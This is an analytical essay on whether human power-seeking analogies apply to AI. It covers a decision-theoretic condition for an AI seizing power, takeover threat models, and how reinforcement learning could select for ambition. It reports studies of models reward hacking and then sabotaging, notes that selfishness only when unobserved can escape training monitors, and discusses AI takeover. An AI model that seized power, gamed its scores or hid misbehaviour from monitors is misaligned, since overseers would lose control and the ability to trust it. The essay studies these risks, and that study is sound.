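# Which features decide whether human power analogies transfer to AI

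## How arguments from human power to AI work

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from human history. Kings annexed their neighbours, generals overthrew the governments that had appointed them, and revolutionaries became tyrants like those they had replaced, but many officials gave up power when their terms ended. Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from such cases about what an AI system would do if it had comparable power or a chance to get it.

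In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that revolutionaries start out sure they are morally superior to the corrupt rulers above them, and that power then corrupts them too, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. He called this tendency "a specific biological adaptation" and thought it no more likely to appear in the code of a well-designed AI than blood in its transistors.

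The other use comes from a discussion of Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long assessment of the argument that AI systems with the wrong objectives would have reason to seek power over people. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had posted a draft for comment. In the thread under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter he addresses as Koen wrote that a whole body of work shows that evolved systems are often power-seeking. When Carlsmith asked which work, Koen mentioned some research on AI but said the comment mainly referred to the extensive literature on kings and empires.

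Koen made this claim about evolved systems, not capable agents in general, while arguing for some optimism. Koen objected that Carlsmith's estimates assumed developers would treat an AI as an evolved black box, when they could also design systems with little incentive to seek power. Yudkowsky and Koen therefore both tie the desire for power to how a mind came about. Yudkowsky was describing a program that had been designed correctly, while Koen was describing a system found by a search process. Today's language models fit neither description well, because nobody writes their dispositions line by line and competition to reproduce didn't shape them. Whether the kings are evidence about such models depends on what made the kings expand.

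### When a human case is evidence

An argument from analogy uses the similarities between a source case and a target case to infer that the target also has some further feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and several have moons. Adding similarities doesn't necessarily strengthen the argument, since a moon counts in favour of life on Mars only if having a moon has something to do with life on Earth.

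In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse made this point a requirement. She distinguished the similarities between two cases from the relations within each case, and held that the relations within the source must be causal. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causal relation could hold in the target. An analogy fails if the target is known to lack the properties and causal relations that are essential in the source. For power, whatever made the general march on the capital must also be able to operate in the AI system. A language model's fluent writing about ambition is a similarity like those in the moon example until someone connects it to what the model does. The model's lack of a body is irrelevant to some arguments, but it defeats an argument in which fear of execution kept the general in barracks.

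The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hesse's causal requirement is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed a dozen properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning, as they attract the electrical fluid. He knew of no cause connecting the properties, and he asked for an experiment. An analogy without a known cause can therefore justify testing a hypothesis. The literature on kings may justify testing the hypothesis that AI systems will seek power, but it takes more than such an analogy to make that hypothesis more probable.

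Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposes a condition similar to Hesse's but more general: a good analogical argument must state a clear relationship that can be generalized. The claim that commanders with weak checks on them seize power more often might meet this condition, but the claim that men whose ancestors gained wives by ruling enjoy ruling cannot be extended to anything without ancestors. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that Bartha's criteria are hard to apply because they rest on ambiguous terms such as "essential" and "critical", and because no formal representation shows how to combine the criteria into a precise conclusion. This objection is fair and may have no answer for analogies in general, but for analogies about seizing power, simple decision theory can help combine the criteria.

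A psychological analogy is an argument from human cases whose outcome depended on human motives or emotions, such as love of status. A structural analogy is an argument from human cases whose outcome depended on the situation (incentives, rivals, weak checks), whatever the actors' inner drives. Yudkowsky was arguing against a psychological analogy. The literature on kings and empires can supply either kind, because one king attacked his neighbour for glory and another because the neighbour was arming. Koen added that bacteria and plants also tend to spread until they have used up whatever is available, if no predator holds them back. That example depends on reproduction rather than motive, but a language model multiplies when a company decides to run more copies of it.

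When an analogy fails, it doesn't support its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. An AI system could seek power for reasons unrelated to primate evolution, just as Mars could have life for reasons unrelated to its moons. The best-known such reason for AI is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful for achieving them.

### How developers make a language model

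Whether a cause of human behavior can also operate in an AI system depends on how the system came to behave as it does. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, and have it predict each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. To predict a usurper's speech or a clerk's resignation letter well, a model has to learn a lot about how usurpers and clerks talk and act. It could therefore acquire human motives through imitation rather than through genes.

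Later stages turn the predictor into an assistant or a worker. The most important stage for questions of power is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Like natural selection, RL strengthens whatever worked, regardless of why it worked, but in RL the developers choose the tasks and the scoring that define what counts as working.

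Training produces a file of weights, which anyone who holds it can copy exactly. Each running copy is an instance, with its own context (the text it is processing) and its own task. Thousands can run at once. A persona is the character a model displays in a given context. Developers train a default persona, usually a helpful assistant, but the same weights can produce others. Human history offers no close parallel to any of this. A general, for example, cannot staff his headquarters with copies of himself.

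These facts also make it unclear what counts as one agent. In a later series of essays on controlling AI, Carlsmith suggests calling each copy of a set of weights a separate AI. Copies of one model would then probably share long-term goals, though he notes that each copy might instead want power for itself, as clones of an egoist would.

### The seizure condition

Carlsmith uses those essays to spell out when an AI would "go rogue", meaning seek power in ways its makers did not intend. He groups the prerequisites under agency, motivation and incentives. Agency requires that the system can search over plans and choose among them, that this planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand, that it sticks to the plan long enough to carry it out, and that its search includes a plan for taking power. Motivation requires that it cares about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough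 to gain power and use it. A system that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes has little use for stolen computers, because they won't help it in time.

Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents plan and pursue outcomes, at least weakly. He finds it harder to judge whether they consider rogue plans or look far enough ahead. He expects developers to supply most of the agency and motivation by default, since a good artificial employee needs them. He is much less sure about incentives.

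Carlsmith's example for incentives is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million and living on the run under another name, and she may go to prison if she fails. Her choice depends on what Carlsmith calls satisfaction (how content she is in her job), ambition (how much she wants the money on those terms), inhibition (how much she minds lying and stealing to get it) and failure aversion (how much she dreads being caught).

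The same considerations fit into one inequality. Let C be the value to the agent of staying loyal, W the value of winning, L the value of trying and failing, and p the chance of success. An agent that weighs outcomes by their probability grabs power when

pW + (1 − p)L > C.

This is the seizure condition. Satisfaction is C and failure aversion shows up in L. Ambition and inhibition both go into W, which stands for the prize minus whatever the agent minds doing to get it. (An agent that hates lying may have lied in the failed attempts too, and then L falls as well.) Collecting the terms in p gives p(W − L) > C − L. As long as winning is better than failing, one can divide by W − L, and the agent seizes power only when p is above the threshold

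p* = (C − L) / (W − L).

At even odds, for instance, the employee steals only if the average of W and L is more than C.

Three invented cases show how the terms interact. The units are arbitrary and loyalty is worth 20 throughout.

| Agent | W | L | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general who craves power and dreads the firing squad | 100 | −200 | 220/300 = 0.73 |
| An AI that wants power as much but loses little by failing | 100 | −10 | 30/110 = 0.27 |
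| An AI that loses little by failing and wants little from power | 30 | −10 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

The general needs nearly a three-in-four chance of success before he acts. An AI without his fear, but otherwise the same, would act at slightly better than one in four. If it also lacked most of his ambition, its threshold would rise to slightly above the general's. The two changes have opposite effects on the threshold and almost cancel in these examples. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p) must exceed (C − L)/(W − C), which is the loss from failure divided by the gain from victory, both measured from loyal service. For the general, that ratio is 220 to 80. Removing the fear cuts the 220 to 30, a factor of about seven, and removing most of the ambition cuts the 80 to 10, a factor of eight.

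People who argue that an AI is safer than a general because it has no lust for power are considering only W, while those who argue that it is more dangerous because it does not fear death are considering only L. Either group may be right about that term and still wrong about the threshold. Nobody has measured these values for a real AI system.

The features that people cite from history affect particular terms. Motives change W. The main human example is the status drive, an evolved desire to outrank others for its own sake. Levers change L and C. A lever is anything a principal (the person or body the agent answers to) can use to reward loyalty or punish disloyalty. The chance of success, p, depends on how many helpers the attempt needs and whether they join, whether anyone can inspect the agent's intentions beforehand, and how capable the agent is compared with the people guarding against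 it.

L also depends partly on motive. The firing squad is part of the general's situation, but his fear of it is a human emotion. The argument "Armies mostly obey, so AI systems will" can therefore rely on human psychology as much as the more pessimistic argument from lust for power does, and it needs the same scrutiny.

The effect of changing one term depends on the others. If the principal makes loyal service worth 25 instead of 20, the ambitious AI's threshold rises only from 0.27 to 0.32, while the modest AI's rises from 0.75 to about 0.88. Rewards for loyalty therefore work best on agents that already wanted little from power. Making failure worse would do more to restrain the ambitious AI, if there is any way to do that to a model. With L at −50, its threshold becomes 0.47.

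As p approaches 1, L stops mattering and the agent only has to prefer winning to loyalty. Carlsmith reads the classic argument for AI takeover as being about this extreme. It assumes a system so capable that it could take over easily and by many different routes. Such a system need not worry about failing, and if it minds lying, it can probably find a route that doesn't require it, so even a slight preference for having power is enough. Without the assumption of easy success, the argument needs all the other terms, which Carlsmith thinks the literature has tended to neglect, including, to some extent, his own earlier report.

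### Agents that do not weigh outcomes

The condition requires the agent to compare outcomes, though not with exact arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes only that the agent thinks about how likely each outcome is and gives the likelier ones more weight. Some agents don't compare outcomes at all. An officer may mind treason so much that W falls below C, and the condition then correctly describes him and predicts loyalty at any odds. Another officer obeys the constitution because that is what officers do, and never asks what a coup would bring him. Unlike the first officer, he makes no calculation that a bigger prize or a weaker garrison would change.

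An agent may not consider a plan because its values rule the plan out, or because it has overlooked something it would be willing to do. An honest employee does not think of embezzling and would reject the idea if she did. Carlsmith contrasts this with a sociopath without guilt who has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour, though he would profit from it. The second case is less reassuring because it relies on the agent continuing to overlook the plan.

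This limit matters in practice for language models. Carlsmith observes that a model asked for a business plan may produce a decent one without choosing its words by predicting their effects and preferring some effects to others. Such a model could behave loyally without having judged loyalty worthwhile. Given the means and a context that reads like the story of a coup, it could also carry out a coup without ever having compared W with C.

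## Why power corrupts people

The historian Lord Acton wrote at the end of the nineteenth century that power tends to corrupt. At least three explanations fit this pattern. Power may change its holders, making decent people greedy or cruel. It may reveal what they already wanted, once no boss or rival holds them back. Or it may attract people who were always going to abuse it, so that rulers are worse than their subjects because of who sought the job.

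A single leader's biography rarely shows whether power corrupted him. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* discusses why Recep Tayyip Erdoğan seemed to many Turks to change from a man of the people into a tyrant. Office may have changed him, he may have always wanted to rule that way but lacked the means, or a milder man might never have run. In *How Power Corrupts*, Blaug points out that corruption takes many forms and has no agreed set of symptoms. He adds that something else could have caused the behaviour in any given case, and raises this possibility even for Hitler.

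These explanations have different consequences for AI. If power changes people, it does so through a response in the human mind that a model may lack. If power attracts abusers, the problem is who seeks office, whereas a company deploys a model whether or not the model seeks deployment. If power reveals what people already wanted, the explanation requires much less of the agent, just that its wishes differ from its principal's and that it held back only because it was weak. The general in the earlier table, for example, stays loyal at a 60% chance of success and rebels at 80% because his threshold is 73%, with no change in his character. An argument from officials whose existing wishes were revealed by power is therefore close to a structural analogy, although those wishes were still human.

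### Experiments with power

Experimenters can rule out the explanation that power attracts corruptible people by assigning power at random. If the people who get power then behave worse than the rest, power either changed them or freed them to act on traits they already had. To tell which, experimenters have to measure character beforehand and track behavior over time. Bad behavior that starts at once and matches earlier character suggests that power freed them, while a slow decline among people who behaved well at first suggests that power changed them.

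Much of this research starts from *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, a 2003 paper in which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed that power activates the tendency to approach rewards. In their account, powerful people feel better, notice opportunities, think more automatically and restrain themselves less, while people without power attend to threats and hold back. The theory holds that power affects the mind directly, but it doesn't predict which rewards a particular person will pursue.

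*Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky et al., 2006) asked people to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their own forehead. About a third of those who had recalled having power drew it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. In further experiments, people who had recalled having power were worse at allowing for what others didn't know and at reading emotions in faces. But the original E experiment had only 57 participants, and *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) found practically no difference between the groups when it repeated the experiment at 20 universities and with an online sample.

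*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015) gave some participants real control over other people's pay, which is a better test of power than asking people to remember having it. Leaders could choose a division that benefited the group or one that shrank the total but increased their own share. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time and measured their personality and hormones. Honest people made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Abuse was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and started with high testosterone.

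The best laboratory evidence here that power changes people is that initially honest leaders became less honest. It isn't conclusive, because a leader who takes more each round may just be learning that nobody punishes it. An agent without hormones or an evolutionary history, such as an AI, could learn the same thing. The testosterone result, by contrast, depends on human biology.

In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported a result that looks more like power revealing character than corrupting it. They measured participants' moral identity, or how important traits such as being fair and caring were to their view of themselves. Some participants then wrote about having power and others about an ordinary day. Afterwards, each could take up to ten points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance in a $100 lottery, but taking too many would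 empty the pool for everyone. People who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and people with a strong one about 5.5. Power seems to have made each group act more in line with the moral identity it already had. However, the experiment used the same writing exercise as Galinsky's, and a large replication would be more useful than further interpretation of the result.

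Random assignment cannot test attraction, because that requires looking at who gains power when people compete for it. *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (Dorf, 2016) summarizes a later book by Keltner, who reports that in a variety of settings considerate people are more likely to gain power than megalomaniacs and sociopaths, because groups prefer to give power to those who will use it for the common good.

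A group experiment suggests a less comforting answer. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) distinguished dominance, rank gained by making others afraid, from prestige, rank that others grant out of respect for someone's skill or knowledge. The researchers put 191 students, all strangers to one another, into 36 same-sex groups. Each student privately ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and every member would get a $5 bonus if it scored well.

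In an experiment where groups of students worked on a puzzle for 20 minutes, students rated the peers they found intimidating as at least as influential as the peers they admired. Perceived influence correlated 0.68 with dominance (being intimidating) and 0.57 with prestige (being admired), and the two qualities were unrelated to each other. Both correlations fell to 0.17 when the researchers measured real influence by how close the group's final answer came to each person's private one. Peers liked the prestigious students and were indifferent to the dominant ones. So intimidation can work even in a group that also rewards competence, though a short puzzle among students is very different from a struggle for the presidency, and the experiment did not test what influential students would do with lasting power.

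### How a taste for rank could evolve

If men of higher rank left more descendants, evolution would have spread heritable traits that helped men to rise, including the desire for status. A man who pursued deference because he enjoyed it would have had more children as a result, whether or not he wanted them. His great-grandsons could then value rank for its own sake, even when it brought them no children.

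There is good evidence for the first step. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. It compared measures of men's status (physical formidability, hunting skill, wealth and political influence) with their marriages and affairs, the number of their children and how many survived. The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31). Status accounted for only about 4% of the differences in men's reproductive success, but selection can build on a small advantage if it lasts for enough generations. The correlation for other male primates was 0.80, though that covered only mating success.

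Von Rueden and Jaeggi found the same correlation between rank and reproductive success, 0.18, among foragers and farmers. Many anthropologists would have expected a much weaker link among foragers, who often share food and decide by consensus, than among farmers, who have land and herds to pass on. The correlation was higher among herders, at 0.29, but it rested on 15 results and did not differ significantly from the others. Similarly, *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* reports that inequality in the number of offspring hardly varied with how people got their food across 90 human populations. Ambition may therefore have increased reproductive success long before there were kings.

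These correlations describe men in recorded societies, and they don't separate an inherited desire for rank from the strength or skill that earns it. They also concern gaining rank, not abusing it. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White explain why people grant so much rank freely. People learned more by copying the most skilled members of their group, and they offered those members deference in exchange for being allowed close enough to copy them. Prestige could be as beneficial as dominance. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, dominant men and prestigious men both had more children within marriage and more affairs, but only prestige was associated with fewer deaths among the children. A person with a strong status drive can therefore satisfy it by becoming an admired hunter or surgeon, without taking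 anything from anyone.

People also resisted those who ranked above them. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm, Barclay and colleagues (1993) asked why people in small societies so often live as political equals when African great apes have marked hierarchies. Christopher Boehm argued that the followers dominate their leaders. !Kung communities in southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men, and the Yaruro in South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. Milder methods were usually enough, and *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists criticism, ridicule, disobedience and desertion among them. Boehm describes the whole community as a coalition that watches for anyone likely to victimize the rest.

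How far back this goes is uncertain. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) questions the old assumption that equality among modern foragers shows how our early ancestors lived. But wherever such coalitions existed, they lowered a bully's chance of success (p in the seizure condition) and made failure worse (L). They did not remove W. The coalitions had to keep watch because some people still wished to dominate others.

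### Yudkowsky's argument from corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky's account of the revolutionary turned tyrant also explains why the revolutionary is sincere. A man who asks to be chief so that he can take more wives will not find many supporters, and people are too imperfect at lying to hide such a motive reliably. Selection could therefore favour men who honestly believe that the tribe needs to remove its present rulers. Such a man discovers only after he wins that he enjoys power and feels that he deserves the wives.

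In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky draws a practical conclusion. If human brains evolved to produce this belief whether or not it is true, then its seeming right to seize power is weak evidence that it is right. Invented numbers show how weak. Suppose that seizing power would truly help the tribe in 1% of the cases in which somebody considers it, and that people recognize 95% of those cases. Suppose also that the evolved bias makes them see a benefit in half of the cases where there is none. When seizing power seems right to such a person, the probability that it is right is

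0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.495) ≈ 2%.

For a mind that makes this mistake in only 1% of the bad cases, the probability is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0099), or about 49%.

Yudkowsky therefore wants people to follow a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it would be good for the tribe. He makes the wording paradoxical on purpose, because a rule against seizing power when it only seems beneficial would fail. Every aspiring ruler would answer that in his case it really is beneficial. Yudkowsky still judges acts by their consequences, and he defends the rule because people who lack it do terrible things. He also imagines minds with the opposite bias, which overestimate the harm their self-serving acts do to others. They would need a rule telling them to benefit themselves even when it seemed to hurt the tribe. Without it, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using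 someone else's oxygen.

Yudkowsky exempts AIs from the human rule on the condition that they "make well-calibrated estimates". This condition matters more than AIs' lack of evolutionary ancestors, because the calculation is the same whether the false alarms come from natural selection or from a flaw in training. A model that wrongly approved of seizing power in half of the bad cases would be as untrustworthy as the revolutionary, and even the mind with a 1% error rate would be wrong in about half the cases where it felt sure. Yudkowsky shows that a designed mind need not share the human bias, but he doesn't estimate how often a trained one would be mistaken.

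### What readers objected

In a comment on *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Phil Goetz complained that Yudkowsky had told a story about males in tribes and then treated the adaptation it described as established. Goetz asked for a definition of corruption and for evidence that people in power are more corrupt than others. He also asked whether the cause was specific to human evolution or came from game theory that would apply equally to competing AIs.

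The complaint was fair in 2008, and later work has answered only part of it. Von Rueden and Jaeggi support the premise that rank brought offspring, and the leaders in Bendahan's study behaved worse when they had more power. Neither study tests whether selection made revolutionaries sincere, and the argument about untrustworthy judgement depends on that claim. Another reader doubted that selection could do this, arguing that "the good of the tribe" is an abstract idea that people form consciously, and that evolution could at most attach a pleasant feeling to it. But that feeling might be enough to make someone stop looking for objections.

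Stuart Armstrong argued that people can become corrupt without any special adaptation, just by carrying on as they always have. A politician who does favours for his friends is corrupt, though a builder who did the same would be a good friend. Someone replied that the politician is using public resources. That is true, but Armstrong's point still holds because the habit is the same and only its reach has grown. A reader commenting on a later repost of Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, added that rulers pursue random bad ideas because their yes-men praise them. An AI system with no love of power could do harm in either way, for instance by continuing to please its user after being put in charge of a budget, or by pursuing bad plans because everyone who reported to it said they were working.

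A commenter called Kaj defended Yudkowsky against Goetz by arguing that competition had given animals fixed personality traits but would not do the same to AIs. An AI could work out that some behaviour was useful, adopt it and later drop it. Goetz answered that if circumstances reward corrupt behaviour, it makes little difference whether the behaviour evolved over many generations or an AI reasoned its way to it in a millisecond. Kaj agreed that this could happen. By the end they were discussing incentives, a question that facts about primates could not settle.

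### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker reached a similar conclusion about AI without the story of the revolutionary. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he defined intelligence as the ability to find new means of attaining a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He thought that people who imagine a clever machine would want to rule are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto it. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They thought we connect intelligence with that drive because the two evolved together in our species.

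The primate figures fit this view. Rank mattered more for mating among male monkeys and apes than status did for reproduction among men, although men are far more intelligent. A strong interest in rank therefore does not require much intelligence. Pinker, LeCun and Zador are right that one can't infer a status drive from ability alone. They also conclude that an AI would not want to take over, but this holds only if nothing else, such as training, imitation of human writing or the usefulness of power, could make it want to.

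An AI without a status drive therefore lacks one source of W, the value of winning. For a human usurper, W includes the enjoyment of rank and whatever he plans to do with power. Take the ambitious AI from the earlier table, with W at 100, L at −10 and C at 20, and suppose that 60 of the 100 came from a status drive. Without that drive W is 40, and if nothing else changes, the threshold for seizing power rises from 0.27 to 30/50, or 0.60. This makes the system much safer while success is doubtful, but if it were certain to succeed, it would still prefer to seize power, because W would still exceed C.

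## Whether AI training selects for ambition

If ambitious behaviour received higher scores than modest behaviour, training could make AI systems ambitious without the evolutionary history that shaped ambition in primates. Selection can also act after training, because companies and customers choose among finished models, and deployed systems might one day compete for computers to run on. The reasons to expect ambition differ for each of these kinds of selection.

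### Blind and guided selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, some kinds leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets all three. AI systems can differ in their goals and in how well they plan. Some systems spread further than others, much as Google's Chrome spread until even Microsoft built its own browser on the same technology. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones or reusing their data and designs.

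Hendrycks's second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish too.

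In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked them. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what decides which individuals reproduce. In blind selection nobody decides, and an animal that looks after itself and takes what it needs will nearly always leave more offspring, whereas in guided selection the outcome depends on what the breeder wants.

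Boudry and Friederich use "domesticated" to mean only that humans control reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated in this sense, since most of them choose their own mates. Fighting dogs are fully domesticated and still dangerous. A weapon would be both, too, if an army improved it by repeatedly selecting the most lethal version.

| Process | What varies | What carries over | What succeeds | Who sets the criterion |
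|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Animals | Genes | Leaving offspring | Nobody |
| Dog breeding | Dogs | Genes | Pleasing the breeder | Breeders |
| Reinforcement learning | Ways of handling a task | Changes to the weights | Scoring highly | Developers |
| Choice among models | Finished models | Weights, data and designs | Adoption | Developers, buyers and regulators |
| Competition among deployed agents | Modified copies | Copied files | Staying in operation and multiplying | Possibly nobody |

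Reinforcement learning looks like breeding in this table, with the important difference that a dog breeder looks at the dog, while an AI developer writes a scoring rule. A program may then apply that rule to far more attempts than any person could read. People guide the selection by choosing the rule, but the selection ignores everything the rule leaves out. Boudry and Friederich compare this opacity to plant breeding before genetics, when potatoes sometimes turned poisonous and nobody knew why. They see no reason for such accidents to favour selfishness. That seems right for traits that don't affect the score, but a trait that raises the score will spread whether or not the developers want it.

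### The same equation

Let x be the share of a population that behaves in a certain way, and let s be how much more this behaviour earns than the alternative. The share then changes at the rate

x' = x(1 − x)s.

This is the simplest case of the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. In the general version, each behaviour grows in proportion to its current share and to the gap between its payoff and the population's average. With two behaviours, the gap for the better one is (1 − x)s, which shrinks as that behaviour becomes more common. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) uses the general version as the basis for a learning algorithm.

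The odds x/(1 − x) grow exponentially at rate s, so the share x takes ln(99)/s time units to rise from 1% to 50%. With s = 0.2, that is about 23 time units, and rising from 50% to 99% takes about another 23.

In reinforcement learning, x can stand for the probability that a model handles a task in a certain way. A formula called a softmax turns a set of numbers into these probabilities, and a policy gradient method changes the numbers in whichever direction raises the average score. The natural policy gradient is a version of this method that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. For a softmax, it gives exactly the replicator equation.

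The ordinary policy gradient differs slightly because it multiplies each update by the behaviour's current probability a second time, as Hennes and colleagues show. With two behaviours, this gives x' = 2x²(1 − x)²s, and the rise from 1% to 50% takes about 270 time units instead of 23 with the same s and learning rate. A behaviour that the model rarely tries therefore spreads slowly, and one that it never tries cannot spread under either equation. Both equations also treat behaviours as separate, but in a neural network they share weights, so rewarding one can change another.

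The equations don't specify which behaviour has the advantage. Taking extra money, permissions or computing time spreads only if it raises the average score on the tasks that developers use. If grabbing resources adds 0.3 to the score on a tenth of the tasks and wastes time on the rest, lowering the score by 0.05, the average advantage is 0.03 − 0.045 = −0.015, and the behaviour dies out. If a model instead grabs resources only on the tasks where this raises the score, the advantage is 0.03, and under the replicator equation the behaviour rises from 1% to 50% in about 153 time units. Such training would produce a habit of taking resources in certain circumstances, and the score wouldn't determine what the model did in any others.

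### Behaviour outside the scored tasks

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this gap on a small scale in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They trained a language model with about a billion weights on 1,500 example answers to imitate two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused when it began with "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. After this first stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

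The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on only the A questions, rewarding correct answers. The reward did not depend on the name, but the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%. On B questions it fell from 40% to zero, although the model had the same knowledge as before. When they trained on B questions instead, the model came to answer as Bob and refused the A questions.

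In a longer version, the labels were years. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Training on 2026 tasks didn't improve it on 2027 tasks either. A developer who kept retraining such a model on its latest failures would always be a year behind. The team planted these conditional characters deliberately and doesn't claim that ordinary training produces such a clean pattern. The experiment shows that a model can score well on some tasks and behave very differently elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

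In their mathematical analysis, if two characters tie for the top score, the ordinary policy gradient steadily increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start. Under the replicator equation, their ratio would stay the same. For example, if a loyal character and an ambitious one both write excellent code, they earn the same coding score, so the outcome depends on which one the model was already more inclined to play. This is mildly reassuring if earlier training has made the loyal character much more common, but the analysis assumes that the characters never change, and real training changes them.

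### What trainers can watch

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) makes the most direct case that AI training favours kindness more than human evolution did. Humans evolved where selfishness and cruelty were often advantageous, and individuals still learn during their lives that they can benefit from selfishness when nobody is looking. Society punishes some of this behaviour but cannot read people's thoughts or watch them all day. Developers can monitor a model continually during training and can try to reward only good behaviour. They also give it far more training in kindness and honesty than any child receives.

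The replicator equation shows how much monitoring is needed to eliminate selfish behaviour. Suppose a selfish act adds 0.2 to the score when it goes unnoticed and subtracts 0.8 when a monitor catches it. If monitors catch a fraction c of selfish acts, the average advantage of acting selfishly is 0.2(1 − c) − 0.8c, or 0.2 − c, so the behaviour dies out if they catch more than one act in five. Trainers therefore don't have to catch every selfish act if they penalize the ones they catch heavily enough. But being selfish only when unobserved is a separate behaviour with a much lower c, and it can spread while plain selfishness is disappearing.

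Davidson himself has doubts about extrapolating from today's friendly chatbots. As models surpass people, trainers may increasingly reward them for making their work look better than it is. He also expects a very large part of future training to take place in automated environments, where a program scores the model on games, software or AI research. Such scores favour whatever makes a system productive. His examples include making progress minute by minute, using resources well, and disliking falling behind schedule.

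None of these is a status drive. Davidson wouldn't particularly expect such training to produce selfish motives unless a faulty score rewarded them by accident. He worries that a system with these drives might, if it took over, fill the future with things of little value to people. He also thinks the mix of drives would vary with a system's job, with counselling systems getting plenty of training in kindness and logistics systems very little. Developers could change this by training a coding model inside a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers, and graders sometimes check how decently it behaves.

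### When cheating pays

Reward hacking is a familiar example of accidental reward. It means earning a high score in training in a way the designers did not intend, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. A fault in the scoring rule gives the cheating a positive s, so training strengthens it just as it would strengthen skill.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking in coding environments used in its real training. The researchers gave a model information about possible cheats. Once the model learned to use them, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. The misconduct spread much less when the researchers told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in that setting. One plausible reason is that cheating against instructions is typical of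 people who also do other bad things, while cheating with permission has little to do with being untrustworthy.

This makes the replicator equation less reassuring. Even if no training task rewards seizing power, rewarding a smaller offence may be enough to bring out a character that would seize it. But because the researchers supplied the cheats, the study is better evidence that misconduct can spread than that it usually does.

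### Whether reward becomes the goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that a model's cheating for reward doesn't show that it wants reward. In his account, reward strengthens some of the computations inside the model, which shapes its behaviour without reward having to become something the model aims at. Similarly, the human taste for rank may have spread because it led to more children, but it isn't a desire for children. The Alice experiment also fits Turner's view, because the model acquired a name and a habit of refusing B questions, neither of which was part of the reward criteria.

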